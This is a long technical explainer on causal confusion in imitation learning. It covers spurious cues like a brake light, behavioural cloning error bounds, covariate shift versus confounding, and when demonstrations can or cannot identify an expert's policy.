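# Why more demonstrations may not correct a policy that has learned the wrong cues

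## How a learned policy comes to rely on the wrong cue

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to do a task from records of someone who already does it well. The result is a policy, a rule that maps an observation, such as a camera image, to an action, such as a steering angle. Engineers like the approach for cars and robot arms because they don't have to write down what good driving or good grasping consists of. A characteristic fault is that the policy can learn to rely on the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) provides the standard illustration.

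In a thought experiment, two neural networks of identical design learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Network A receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, while Network B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both fit the recordings closely, but B drives well on the road and A does not, even though A had strictly more information. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver presses the brake, and A has learned to brake when the light is on. The light is an effect of braking, but in the recordings it predicts braking so well that the pedestrian in front of the car adds almost nothing to the fit. De Haan and colleagues later produced the same pattern in simulators.

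Collecting more recordings might fix network A, but that depends a good deal on what the new recordings contain.

### Learning from actions and learning from choices

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of observations together with the expert's actions. Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, treats a pile of demonstrations as an ordinary prediction problem: given the observation, predict what the expert did. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, write the objective in essentially this form:

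π̂ = argmin over π in Π of E₍s,a₎∼D [ ℓ(π(s), a) ]

Here D is the set of demonstrations, s is an observed state, and a is the expert's action in that state. Π is the set of policies the network can represent, and ℓ is a penalty for choosing a different action from the expert's. Training searches Π for the policy with the lowest average penalty. The formula doesn't include the expert's reasons, so a policy that responds to the light and one that responds to the road get the same average penalty if they choose the same actions on the recorded frames.

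Preference learning starts from judgements instead of actions. A rater looks at two recorded stretches of behaviour, or trajectories, and picks the better one. An algorithm then fits a reward function r, which assigns a number to each moment and adds the numbers up over the trajectory, and a policy trains to collect as much of that reward as it can. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, state as follows:

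P(rater prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

If r(A) = 1 and r(B) = 3, this gives 20.1 / (2.7 + 20.1), or about 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards, so rewards of 11 and 13 would give the same result. Fitting means choosing the r that makes the raters' choices as probable as possible.

Suppose that in trajectory A the car drives past a pedestrian waiting to cross, and in trajectory B it stops. A reward function that gives two extra points for stopping predicts that 88% of raters will prefer B, and so does one that gives two extra points for a lit brake light. Adding more pairs like this will not distinguish the two functions, but a policy trained on the second can score very well by riding the brake on an empty road. Tien and colleagues use the term "reward misidentification" for cases where the learned reward has a low error on held-out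 comparisons but a policy optimised against it behaves badly.

### Observing a light and setting it

Causal inference has a notation for what went wrong. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) uses p(y | x) for the distribution of y among cases where x happened to take a certain value, and p(y | do(x)) for the distribution of y when someone intervenes to set x to that value. In one of its examples, the gauge reading on an espresso machine predicts the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge and forcing the needle to zero doesn't change the pressure.

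The brake light works like the gauge. In recorded frames where the light is on, the driver is nearly always braking, so p(brake | light on) is close to 1. If a mechanic wires the light to stay on and the driver takes an empty road, the driver brakes no more than usual, so p(brake | do(light on)) is just the driver's ordinary rate of braking. Behavioural cloning estimates the first probability. The second answers the causal question that *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) poses, which is how the expert's action would change if someone intervened to set the state.

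An input like the light is a spurious cue, meaning it predicts the expert's action (or the rater's choice) in the training data but does not cause it. In a 2018 workshop version of their paper, de Haan and colleagues stress that the correlation is real and holds in fresh recordings of the same driver. They distinguish this fault from ordinary overfitting, where a network memorises accidents of its sample. Accidental correlations fade as the sample grows, but this one persists.

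Such a correlation usually comes from a confounder, a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate. De Haan and colleagues treat the driver's previous action as the confounder. Braking a moment ago turned on the light, and because people brake for seconds at a time, it also goes along with braking now. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the road hazard as the confounder, because the hazard makes the driver brake and also brings on the light. The difference matters because the previous action is in the record for the learner to use, while a hazard may lie outside the camera's view. In that case it is a hidden confounder, one that the learner cannot observe.

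Some spurious cues come from how people collected the data rather than from the expert's past actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) gives an example. In its "Bookshelf" task, a robot must pull a book out horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lies on top of it. The training set held equal numbers of both motions, but each motion occurred more often in front of a certain background colour. The test kept the background white, the colour associated with horizontal pulling, and varied the other books. One diagnostic tool, which compared failed states with successful ones, attributed the failures to the stacked book, but the white background was the actual cause. Another method, which traced failures back to particular demonstrations and then rebalanced the dataset, reached an 84% success rate.

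In causal confusion, a learned policy or reward relies on a spurious cue and fails when that cue no longer coincides with the true cause. (De Haan and colleagues mostly call this "causal misidentification" in the 2019 paper.) A policy that fails this way can still act skilfully. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites the video game CoinRun, in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Agents there can learn to run skilfully to the right whether or not a coin is there.

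### Why held-out accuracy misses the fault

The usual way to check a trained network is to train it on some of the recordings and measure how well it predicts the rest. This check is nearly useless for detecting causal confusion.

A dataset might contain 10,000 frames in which the driver brakes 50 times, for 20 frames each time. In every frame, the light shows whether the brake was down one frame earlier. The rule "brake if and only if the light is on" errs on the first frame of each braking episode, when the light is still off, and on the first frame after it, when the light is still on. That makes 100 errors, or 99% accuracy, and another 10,000 frames from the same driver will give 99% again. But if the rule drives the car, the car never brakes, because the light is off at the start and stays off until the car brakes. The test accuracy barely reflects this failure because knowing when to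 start braking is most of the task, but the driver starts braking in only 50 frames, or 0.5% of the test.

Held-out recordings preserve the correlation because the expert was driving when they were made. Once the learner drives, its own actions control the light. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) give the same warning about stop signs in their paper on *ChauffeurNet*, a driving system from Waymo. A network that can see the car's past motion may learn to stop only when the car is already slowing down, and would then never stop when driving on its own. The opposite error can also occur. In Spencer and colleagues' example, a car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking because its previous action was "brake". This is latching, in which a policy repeats its own previous action because the expert's successive actions were correlated. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), on sequence models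 used for control, describes the mechanism as a delusion in which an agent mistakes its own actions for evidence about the task. Here, the network treats its own braking as evidence of a hazard because the human driver's braking was good evidence of one.

The learner's mistakes also lead it into situations that the recordings don't cover. An attentive driver never reaches a pedestrian at full speed with the brake off, but the light-following policy does so at its first crossing. That situation is outside the support of the training data, which is the set of situations that occur in the data with non-zero probability. Spencer and colleagues measure the problem with the ratio of how often the learner is in a state to how often the expert was. If the learner spends 10% of its time in a state where the expert spent 0.1%, the ratio is 100, which is bad but leaves some examples to learn from. If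 the expert was never in that state, the ratio is infinite.

The bookshelf robot fails for the simpler reason that it is tested on a combination of wall colour and correct motion that was rare in training. Its own actions do not change the wall colour. Held-out data with the same proportions as the training data would give little warning of this failure.

### Three things that go by the name of "more data"

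Collecting more samples from the same situations means recording the same driver, car and roads for longer. This reduces sampling noise, but the light-following rule scores 99% on ten million frames, just as it did on ten thousand. The extra frames could still help, because ten million frames contain 50,000 moments when braking begins and the light is still off, and a network flexible enough to use both the road and the light could learn from them. How much this helps in practice has to be measured. Bansal and colleagues had 30 million examples, about 60 days of continual driving, and found that with pure imitation the car still got stuck behind, or collided with, a vehicle parked on a narrow street. They attribute this mainly to errors that accumulate once the network drives, so the result is not a clean test of spurious cues.

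Demonstrations from new situations can change the correlation between a cue and the expert's action, but only if the cue varies while the true cause stays the same, or the reverse. Recordings from a car whose dashboard brake light has burned out would do this, as would robot demonstrations with the background colours swapped. A thousand hours of driving in a new city with the same dashboard would not, because the light would still predict braking just as well. Demonstrations that separate the cue from the cause are hard to arrange when nobody has noticed the cue.

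The remaining option is to let network A drive, with safeguards for pedestrians, and ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches. Data collected this way are on-policy, while recordings of states the expert visited are off-policy. On-policy data are attractive because relying on the light takes the car straight to states where the light and the hazard do not coincide. But *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) observes that such methods change the states on which the training loss is evaluated, not the relation between what the imitator observes and what the expert does. If the expert brakes for something the camera cannot see, asking about more states will not make it visible.

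So "would more data fix it?" has no answer until one says which data.

### From road brightness to causal confusion

Builders of driving networks met this problem long before it had a name. Pomerleau (1989), in *ALVINN*, described a road-following network that received a camera image and a signal for whether the road had been lighter or darker than its surroundings in the previous image. It also had to output that signal for the current image. Because the answer rarely changes between two images, the network could have copied the input signal to the output, so Pomerleau fed it random values early in training to prevent this. He also called for training examples varied enough to cover the conditions the network will meet, and for examples of recovery after a mistake. These are two of the three meanings of "more data" above, and neither refers to the volume of data.

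Copying of past steering was also a concern in a later project, a half-metre off-road truck. Net-Scale Technologies' *Autonomous Off-Road Vehicle Control Using End-to-End Learning* (2004) records that the team planned to show the network two consecutive frames but dropped the idea because the current turn, which is a good guess at the right answer, was "hidden in the input". In *Off-Road Obstacle Avoidance through End-to-End Learning* (2006), LeCun, Muller and colleagues predicted that a truck trained on several frames would turn in circles, though they never built that version. The single-frame network they did build disagreed with the human driver on 35.8% of test frames but still avoided nearly all the obstacles, so it drove decently despite a poor held-out score. A network trained on several frames would presumably have scored better, even if it drove the truck in circles.

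De Haan and colleagues named the problem "causal confusion" in 2018 and analyzed it more fully in 2019. In 2021, Spencer and colleagues agreed that the failures occur but disagreed about their cause. They argued that the learner in these experiments can observe the previous action, so there is no true confounder, and that the failures come from finite data or from a network that cannot represent the expert's policy. On that view, a flexible enough network would learn to brake for the pedestrian if it had unlimited demonstrations covering every state it could encounter.

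## What demonstrations determine in theory when the learner sees all that the expert sees

There is a proof behind the claim that enough varied demonstrations would teach a flexible network to brake for the pedestrian. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2020), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, draw the expert's situation as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to whatever it directly influences. Suppose the learner can see every variable with an arrow into the expert's action, and no hidden confounder acts on that action. Then the learner matches the expert by copying one conditional distribution:

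π(action | inputs) = P(action | direct causes of the action)

Cloning estimates P(action | all inputs). When the learner sees everything the expert sees, this equals P(action | direct causes of the action), because the other inputs add no information about the action once the direct causes are known. For example, if the learner can see the pedestrian, the brake light doesn't help it predict whether the expert will brake.

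In that paper's terms, the expert's performance is imitable, meaning that some policy computable from the observed data is certain to match it. The performance need not be identifiable, meaning that the observed distribution and the stated assumptions fix its value. Recordings without a reward signal can't fix the expert's score, so the learner can match the expert without anyone being able to compute how well either performs.

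The theorem takes the distribution P as given, which in practice means unlimited data. Spencer and colleagues state the matching result that cloning converges on the expert's policy if the learner observes every relevant variable and the demonstrations cover every state (full support). The policy class must also contain the expert's policy. If the driver reacts to something outside the camera's view, the guarantee no longer holds, however many recordings are added.

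### One switch in a hundred steps

A car waits at a red traffic light with the brake on and pulls away when the light turns green. Each recording lasts 100 steps. At each step the driver either brakes or presses the throttle, switching from brake to throttle exactly once per recording. The learner sees the traffic light and the previous action.

The rule "repeat the previous action" is wrong only at the switch, so it scores 99% at every dataset size, as the brake-light rule did. A car controlled by this rule never starts moving, because the brake is on at the beginning and the rule keeps it on.

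The rule "throttle if and only if the light is green" is right in every frame. The two rules differ in a fraction e = 0.01 of frames, so a dataset of N frames contains about Ne that distinguish them, or 100 when N is 10,000. If e were one in 100,000, a dataset of that size would contain 0.1 such frames on average, and about nine datasets in ten would contain none. Recording for longer helps here because the expected number of distinguishing frames grows in proportion to N.

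More demonstrations don't help if the cue and the cause agree everywhere. Suppose every junction in the recordings has a walk sign that goes dark in the same frame that the traffic light turns green. "Throttle when the walk sign is dark" and "throttle when the light is green" then choose the same action in every frame, so they give the recorded actions the same likelihood however many demonstrations there are. This doesn't contradict the consistency result, which assumes full support, because a green light with a lit walk sign has zero probability in the recordings.

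The cue that always agrees with the cause is less dangerous, at least at first. A policy that picks the expert's action in every state along the expert's route will follow the same route, so a policy that relies on the walk sign drives correctly at those junctions and fails only at one where the sign is broken or missing. The previous action disagrees with the cause once per episode, and that is enough to make a policy that relies on it fail on its first drive.

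### Counting wrong episodes instead of wrong frames

The copying rule looks good when the score counts frames, because it gets only 1% of them wrong, but it makes at least one mistake in every episode. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) base their analysis of cloning on whether an episode contains any mistake.

Two deterministic policies that start from the same place pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in an episode is the same whichever one is driving. If a learner disagrees with the expert in only a few recorded episodes, it will therefore also do so in only a few of the episodes it drives itself. Frame-by-frame accuracy can be lower when the learner drives, because after its first mistake it may spend the rest of the episode in states where it does badly.

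Training can approach this target with the logarithmic loss, which most language models and many robot policies use. The penalty for a recorded action is log(1/p), where p is the probability the policy gave that action. A hedged copying rule, which repeats the previous action with 99% probability, incurs a penalty of about 1.0 over the 99 steps it gets right and 4.6 at the switch, or 5.6 per episode. The traffic-light rule's penalty is zero. After ten episodes the recorded actions are e⁵⁶ times as probable under the traffic-light rule, which would be enough to choose between the two rules if they were the only candidates.

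For a deterministic expert in a finite policy class Π, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here J is the average total reward in an episode, π* is the expert, π̂ is the learned policy, R is the range of the total reward, and n is the number of recorded episodes. With a thousand candidate policies, R = 1 and δ = 5%, the right-hand side is about 85/n, so 850 episodes bring the gap down to 0.1 and 8,500 bring it down to 0.01. A million candidates raise the 85 only to 140. The length of the episode doesn't appear, except through R if each step can earn its own reward. (If the expert acts partly at random, the gap can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so that halving it takes four times the data.)

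They also prove that on some simple problems, with only two candidate policies, no method can get the gap below a constant times H/n, where H is the number of steps in an episode and each step earns up to 1. This holds even for methods that query the expert in states the learner reaches. So when the policy class contains the expert and the same network acts at every step, on-policy data have no general advantage over plain recordings, contrary to what researchers had long assumed.

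In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the imitator the same architecture as the expert so that it could represent the expert's policy. The gap between imitator and expert didn't grow with episode length on a simulated walking task or the Atari game BeamRider. It grew on a task of closing brackets in the right order, and they attributed this to longer sequences needing a more complex expert.

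One of Foster and colleagues' constructions bears directly on spurious cues. They add a state where a learner can find out which of two policies the expert follows, but the expert never visits it. Recordings therefore don't include that state, and a learner that drives and asks for corrections doesn't reach it either. A learner that deliberately visits it identifies the expert's policy within a few episodes. Foster and colleagues call the example "somewhat contrived", but the same logic applies to rigging a dashboard light and watching what the driver does.

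### Why training can keep the cue anyway

The bound offers little reassurance about a real network. By a naive count, a network with a million 32-bit weights can represent up to 2 to the power of 32 million policies, so the right-hand side stays above 1 until n passes about 177 million episodes. Networks learn useful things from far fewer episodes, so what they learn must depend on something other than this count. It depends largely on which of several well-fitting policies training reaches first.

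A two-input model shows how a policy can keep using a cue despite counterexamples. One input is +1 if there is a pedestrian and −1 if not, and the other is +1 if the brake light is on and −1 if it is off. The model brakes when a × pedestrian + b × light is positive. The pedestrian input always matches the driver's action, while the light matches it in 99% of frames. The weights a and b start at zero, and training adjusts them by gradient descent on the logarithmic loss, repeatedly changing each weight in the direction that lowers the loss.

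Every frame in which the inputs agree pushes both weights up by the same amount, so the light gains weight almost as fast as the pedestrian. The equations for very small steps have an exact solution. Measuring training time as the number of steps multiplied by their size, the weights develop as follows:

| Training time | Weight on pedestrian (a) | Weight on light (b) | Pedestrian signal needed to outvote the light |
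|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 74% of normal |
| 1,000 | 5.2 | 2.3 | 45% of normal |
| 1,000,000 | 12.2 | 2.3 | 19% of normal |

The light's weight settles at ½ log(99), or about 2.3, and never returns to zero. The pedestrian's weight keeps growing, but only with the logarithm of training time. The model brakes correctly for a clearly visible pedestrian even when the light is off, but it needs long training to do so for a faint one, at half the normal strength.

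In this calculation, the weights depend on the split but not on the size of the dataset. Ten thousand frames and ten million frames with the same 99:1 split produce the same weights at the same training time. The light's weight settles at ½ log((1 − e)/e), where e is the fraction of frames in which the light is wrong. This limit falls to 1.1 if the light is wrong in 10% of frames, and to zero if it is wrong in half of them.

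A separate mechanism involves memorisation. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2020) analyses the linear classifier with the widest margin, which is roughly the one that separates the training examples using the smallest total weight. Linear models tend towards this classifier when trained for a long time. The paper splits the training set into a majority, where the spurious cue points to the right label, and a minority, where it points to the wrong one. It then compares the total weight needed to classify just the minority correctly without the cue with the weight needed to classify the whole set correctly without it, and calls a gap between the two a geometric skew. The widest-margin classifier must give the cue substantial weight if the minority needs far less weight than the whole set, but only a small weight if the two amounts are nearly equal.

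When memorising exceptions takes only small weights, the classifier may use the cue for most frames and memorise the rest. Suppose each frame has its own quirk, such as a pattern of sensor noise, which an overparameterised model (one with more adjustable weights than it needs to fit the data) can memorise. All the frames also share a trace of the true cause, with 0.05 of the quirk's strength. The smallest weight norm that gets k frames right by a margin of 1 is then 1/√(1/k + 0.05²). If 1% of frames are exceptions, the ratio of the norm needed for the exceptions to the norm needed for the whole set is 0.18 with a thousand frames, 0.46 with ten thousand, 0.85 with a hundred thousand and 0.98 with a million.

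When the learner sees all that the expert sees, more of the same data does help. A policy that relies on the wrong cue has to memorize each exception separately, while using the true cause takes the same capacity for any number of frames. With enough demonstrations, using the true cause therefore becomes the simpler way to fit the data. The model must be able to detect the cause in its input, and the weaker the cause's trace there, the more demonstrations are needed. A model with no spare capacity to memorize exceptions would have used the cause from the start, so a larger network can do worse than a smaller one trained on the same recordings.

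### Why recordings do not reveal the causes

An engineer might hope to avoid all this by first working out which inputs cause the expert's actions, and then training on those inputs alone. Proposition 1 of De Haan and colleagues gives a reason to do this. Under certain assumptions, if a learner's causal model correctly predicts what the expert would do if someone set the state to x, for every x, then it must have the same arrows into the action as the true model. A policy that is safe under every possible change of state therefore needs the right list of causes.

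The main assumption is faithfulness, which means that every conditional independence in the data follows from the causal graph. Standard causal discovery methods, such as the PC algorithm, rely on this assumption when they delete the edge between two variables that become independent once other variables are held fixed.

In imitation learning the variables to hold fixed are the previous state and the previous action. If an input still carries information about the expert's current action after that, it is a cause, and otherwise it is a nuisance. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simulated task in which a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The state has two true causes of the expert's action, the car's position and its velocity, and de Haan and colleagues added the previous action as a nuisance. They measured the information in bits:

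| Input | Information about the expert's action | With the previous state and action held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First true cause | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second true cause | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (nuisance) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

By this test, nothing causes the expert's action, because the simulator is deterministic. Anyone who knows where the car was, how fast it was going and what the driver did can calculate where it is now, so the current position adds no information. Faithfulness rules out this kind of independence, which comes from the physics rather than from a missing arrow in the causal graph.

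The estimated information kept by the nuisance, the previous action, is also slightly higher than that for either true cause. This figure has to be estimation error, since the previous action is among the variables held fixed and so can't add information. The method's error is therefore at least as large as its estimates for the true causes. More demonstrations would reduce the error, but all three estimates would then approach zero, and the test still couldn't distinguish the true causes from the nuisance.

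De Haan and colleagues point out that the same thing happens whenever part of the state is constant or predictable. The frame of the windscreen never changes between images, and a robot with a fixed goal sees the same goal at every step. They also tried a Bayesian search, which assigns probabilities to many possible lists of causes according to how well each fits the demonstrations. Using the result as a starting point for later experiments in the environment saved some early trials on MountainCar but made no difference on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot.

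Cloning may still succeed on MountainCar. A more promising comparison is whether the previous action helps predict the current one once the learner knows the current position and velocity. If the expert acts on position and velocity alone, it doesn't, and sufficiently varied data will show this. A flexible cloned policy makes this comparison implicitly when it fits the recordings, but it needs frames in which the previous action differs from the correct one. In MountainCar, these occur when the car changes direction.

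### A causal fault or a shift in the inputs

De Haan and colleagues and Spencer and colleagues disagree on this point. De Haan and colleagues describe the failure as causal, while Spencer and colleagues describe it as covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs differs between training and use but the right response to each input stays the same.

In do-notation, state and action are confounded only if P(a | do(s)) differs from P(a | s). An expert who acts on the current state takes the same action whether that state arose naturally or someone set it up, so the two probabilities are equal in the benchmarks that de Haan and colleagues used. On this account, the learner makes few errors, but they are concentrated where they do harm, because it relies on inputs that predict the action very well in the recordings and then change as soon as the learner takes over.

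Both positions are correct under their own assumptions. If the expert never visits state s, P(a | s) is undefined because there are no cases to average over, but P(a | do(s)) is still defined. De Haan and colleagues want a policy that works in such states. Spencer and colleagues assume full support, so no such states exist. The practical question is whether the recordings come close enough to full support, which cannot be determined from the notation.

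Spencer and colleagues also tested whether including the previous action as an input harms cloned policies. They trained policies on 25 expert trajectories, with and without it, and averaged the scores over seven random seeds. On MountainCar, the average score was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, compared with −99.6 for the expert, so there was no sign of harm. On harder tasks, including it lowered the score from 5,349 to 4,451 for Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, and from 3,353 to 2,919 for the four-legged Ant. Scores varied enough between runs that these drops could be due to chance, but that variation could also hide a real effect. Spencer and colleagues say that better optimisation and different network designs gave reasonable results for cloning where de Haan and colleagues and others had reported poor ones.

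### Three regimes and their error bounds

If the failure is covariate shift, its severity depends on whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the expert visits the states that the learner will reach. Spencer and colleagues sort problems into three regimes on this basis. They assume unlimited data in all three, so any remaining error comes from the limits of the policy class.

In the formulas, T is the number of steps in an episode, and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The error ε is the share of the expert's states in which the cloned policy picks the wrong action. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the learner visits a state to how often the expert does. u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards.

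| Regime | Conditions | Bound on cloning's extra cost | With T = 100, ε = 0.01, u = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | The class contains the expert | 0, because ε falls to 0 | 0 |
| Goldilocks | The class lacks the expert, but C is finite | the smaller of TCuε and T²ε | 10 if C = 10 |
| Hard | The class lacks the expert, and the learner reaches states the expert never visits | T²ε | 100 |

An extra cost of 100 is the worst possible result in a 100-step episode, so in the hard regime 99% accuracy on the recordings guarantees nothing. In the easy regime, Spencer and colleagues advise collecting as much data as possible and using a broad policy class. They think that many real problems fall in the Goldilocks regime, where the recordings contain some examples of every situation but too few of the ones the learner gets into. For these problems they propose ALICE, a family of methods that run the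 learner in a simulator to find which states it reaches. One version then gives more weight to the recorded frames from those states, which reduces the bound to order Tε without new demonstrations if it can estimate the weights well.

The T² bound comes from earlier work. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives two theorems in which ε means different things. It is the average error over the states the expert visits in the theorem with T²ε, and over the states the learner visits in the theorem with uTε. Spencer and colleagues use the learner's distribution for both when they restate the results. That must be a slip, because an error rate of ε in the learner's own states adds up to Tε mistakes over T steps, so the bound would not be quadratic in T.

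The two errors can be far apart. In the traffic-light example, the copying rule's error on the expert's frames is 0.01. But if the rule is driving and the light turns green at step 20, it brakes from step 20 through step 100 when it should accelerate, so its error in its own states is 0.81. With u = 1, the linear bound then gives an extra cost of 81, which matches the rule's actual extra cost. So the linear bound is no help to a policy that does badly in its own states. Ross and colleagues' DAgger algorithm tries to lower the error in the policy's own states by collecting on-policy data in rounds and training each new policy on all the data so far.

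Some problems fall well short of the quadratic worst case. Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example in which a model predicts each output from the previous one. The model errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous output, as it is in training. In use it receives its own previous output, so one error reverses every later output until another error reverses them back. Their formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps and about 475 in 1,000, the latter not much better than guessing.

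### When the policy class lacks the expert

Since 2024, theorists have focused on the condition that Spencer and colleagues singled out. In Foster and colleagues' analysis, if the best policy in the class differs from the expert by ε, one standard bound for cloning gains a term of RHε, which more episodes do not reduce. With R and H both at 100 and ε at 0.01, this term is again 100.

In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) measure how far apart two policies are by comparing the distributions of whole episodes they produce. Even if the class contains a policy quite close to the expert, cloning with the logarithmic loss can settle on one whose squared distance from the expert is about H times as large. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step runs into the same factor, including methods that query the expert.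 They also show that the recordings already contain enough information to avoid the factor, but the estimator that does so requires an optimisation that is impractical at any realistic scale.

Their paper cites de Haan and colleagues and Spencer and colleagues as evidence that failures of this kind come from a policy class that is too narrow. For example, when a learner doesn't see everything the expert sees, its policies can't depend on the missing input, so its policy class can't contain the expert's policy. The same failure can then be described as either a causal fault or a misspecified model.

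Experiments with language models support this. In *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?*, Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to turn a base model into an expert at arithmetic puzzles or mathematics problems, then trained a fresh copy of the same base model on the expert's answers. Because the two models had the same design, the student could represent the expert, and it matched the expert's accuracy. Letting the student write its own answers and scoring them against the expert's probabilities gave no further gain. When the demonstrations came from a much stronger model, the student fell well short of it. Zhang and colleagues also prove that such a shortfall can occur even when there is only one decision to make, so errors building up over time can't be the only cause. The expert may rarely produce the kind of answer that the student can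 learn.

Demonstrators who make mistakes cause a different problem. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider an expert whose actions are each replaced by noise with some probability, and a learner that wants to do as well as the expert would without the noise. They prove that the number of recorded episodes needed can grow exponentially with episode length, while querying the expert in states the learner itself reaches reduces this to polynomial growth. This is plausible because a driver who slips on 5% of steps gets through a 100-step episode without a slip only about 0.6% of the time, so recordings of that driver mostly show what happens after a slip.

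Continuous actions, such as steering angles and joint torques, add another difficulty. Foster and colleagues' proof counts any disagreement with the expert as a complete one, so a policy that steers 3.01 degrees where the expert steered 3.00 is wrong. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that this makes the guarantee ill-suited to continuous control. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that with simple policies the error can grow exponentially over an episode, even in systems that look harmless, and that no change of training algorithm avoids this without further interaction. More complex policies can help, and ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the expert data are sufficiently spread out. A robotics team with a fixed budget would therefore do better to vary its demonstrations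 than to repeat them.

Spencer and colleagues' diagnosis has largely become the standard one. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) advises engineers to trace imitation failures to data coverage, history length, training choices and shifts at deployment, not to supervised learning as such. De Haan and colleagues would agree with most of this. Both groups hold that inputs revealing the previous action cause the most trouble, that a policy can have a low error on held-out recordings and still drive very badly, and that querying the expert in the right states can fix the problem. But De Haan and colleagues would first search for the true causes by experiment, while Spencer and colleagues would start with a broader policy class, more data and, if a simulator is available, better weights on the demonstrations already recorded. Spencer and colleagues fully accept the causal explanation in one case, when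 a hidden confounder can make cloning fail even with unlimited data.

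## What demonstrations cannot determine in theory when the expert knows more

Drones that film a motorway from above record the speed and position of every car but not its tail lights. The drivers can see the tail light of the car in front, and they speed up or slow down partly because of it. Zhang and colleagues build a very small model of this mismatch in which cloning fails however many recordings it is given.

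Every quantity in the model is 0 or 1. Z stands for the recorded speeds and positions, L for the tail light ahead, X for the driver's acceleration, and Y for the reward, which nobody records. U covers whatever else affects the light. Z and U are independent fair coins, and three rules give the rest:

L = Z ⊕ U

X = Z ⊕ ¬L

Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L

The sign ⊕ ("exclusive or") gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they match, and ¬ swaps 0 and 1. Putting the rule for X into the rule for Y gives Y = ¬L ⊕ L, which is always 1, so the expert never fails. Putting the rule for L into the rule for X gives X = ¬U, so the expert's action is unrelated to Z.

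| Z | U | L | Expert's X | Expert's reward | Reward for X = 0 | Reward for X = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For either value of Z, the expert accelerates half the time. A perfect clone of P(x | z) therefore accelerates with probability 0.5 and gets an average reward of 0.5. No other rule based on Z does better, because each action is rewarded in only one of the two rows that share a value of Z. More demonstrations would only make the estimate of P(x | z) more precise.

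Unlike the dashboard light that misled network A, the tail light is a real cause of the expert's action, and the learner can't see it. This clone also has a different held-out score, predicting the driver's action only 50% of the time. That score is some warning, but a driver who accelerated at random would produce the same recordings.

### Matching the expert and knowing the score

The example of the random driver suggests why a guarantee has to cover more than one possible model. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the expert's performance imitable only if a single policy matches it in every model that fits both the causal diagram and the recordings. A policy's performance is identifiable only if it is the same in all those models. Two small diagrams show that neither property implies the other.

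In one diagram, pressing the brake (X) slows the car (W), and the slowing determines the passenger's comfort (Y), which nobody records. Nothing else links the driver's choice to comfort. The learner can brake at random, as often as the driver did, and the passenger's comfort will have the same distribution:

P(y | do(π)) = Σ P(y | w) P(w | x) P(x) = P(y)

The sum runs over all values of w and x. An imitator can match the expert's performance, but nobody can compute that performance because the data don't include comfort.

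The other diagram adds a hidden hazard U that affects both the driver's braking and the outcome, and here the outcome is recorded. Zhang and colleagues set the braking X = U, the slowing W = X and the outcome Y = U ⊕ ¬W, so the driver's outcome is always 1. A learner that can't see U gets 1 only when its action equals U, which is half the time whatever policy it follows. The front-door criterion, a standard rule that traces an effect through an intermediate variable (here W), still identifies the effect of each policy. An analyst could therefore work out that every policy available to the learner scores 0.5, but could not offer a better one.

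### Choosing the inputs to clone on

Zhang and colleagues also give a test for whether a diagram allows imitation. It begins by deleting every arrow that leaves the action X, which removes the action's own effects. Any remaining association between X and the outcome Y must come from shared causes. The learner then needs a set Z of its available inputs that accounts for all of that association:

(Y ⊥ X | Z) in the diagram without arrows out of X

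The symbol ⊥ means "independent of". A set of inputs that passes this test satisfies what they call the π-backdoor criterion, and the policy that clones P(x | z) then matches the expert. They prove that the criterion is sufficient and necessary, so if no set of inputs passes, the diagram doesn't guarantee that imitation can match the expert.

In the motorway model, the tail light L affects both the driver's action and the reward. The learner could account for that link only by observing L, which isn't among its inputs. If the light affected the driver's action but not the reward, the speeds and positions would pass the test and ordinary cloning would work. A missing cause of the expert's action does harm only if it also affects the reward through a path that the learner's inputs don't account for.

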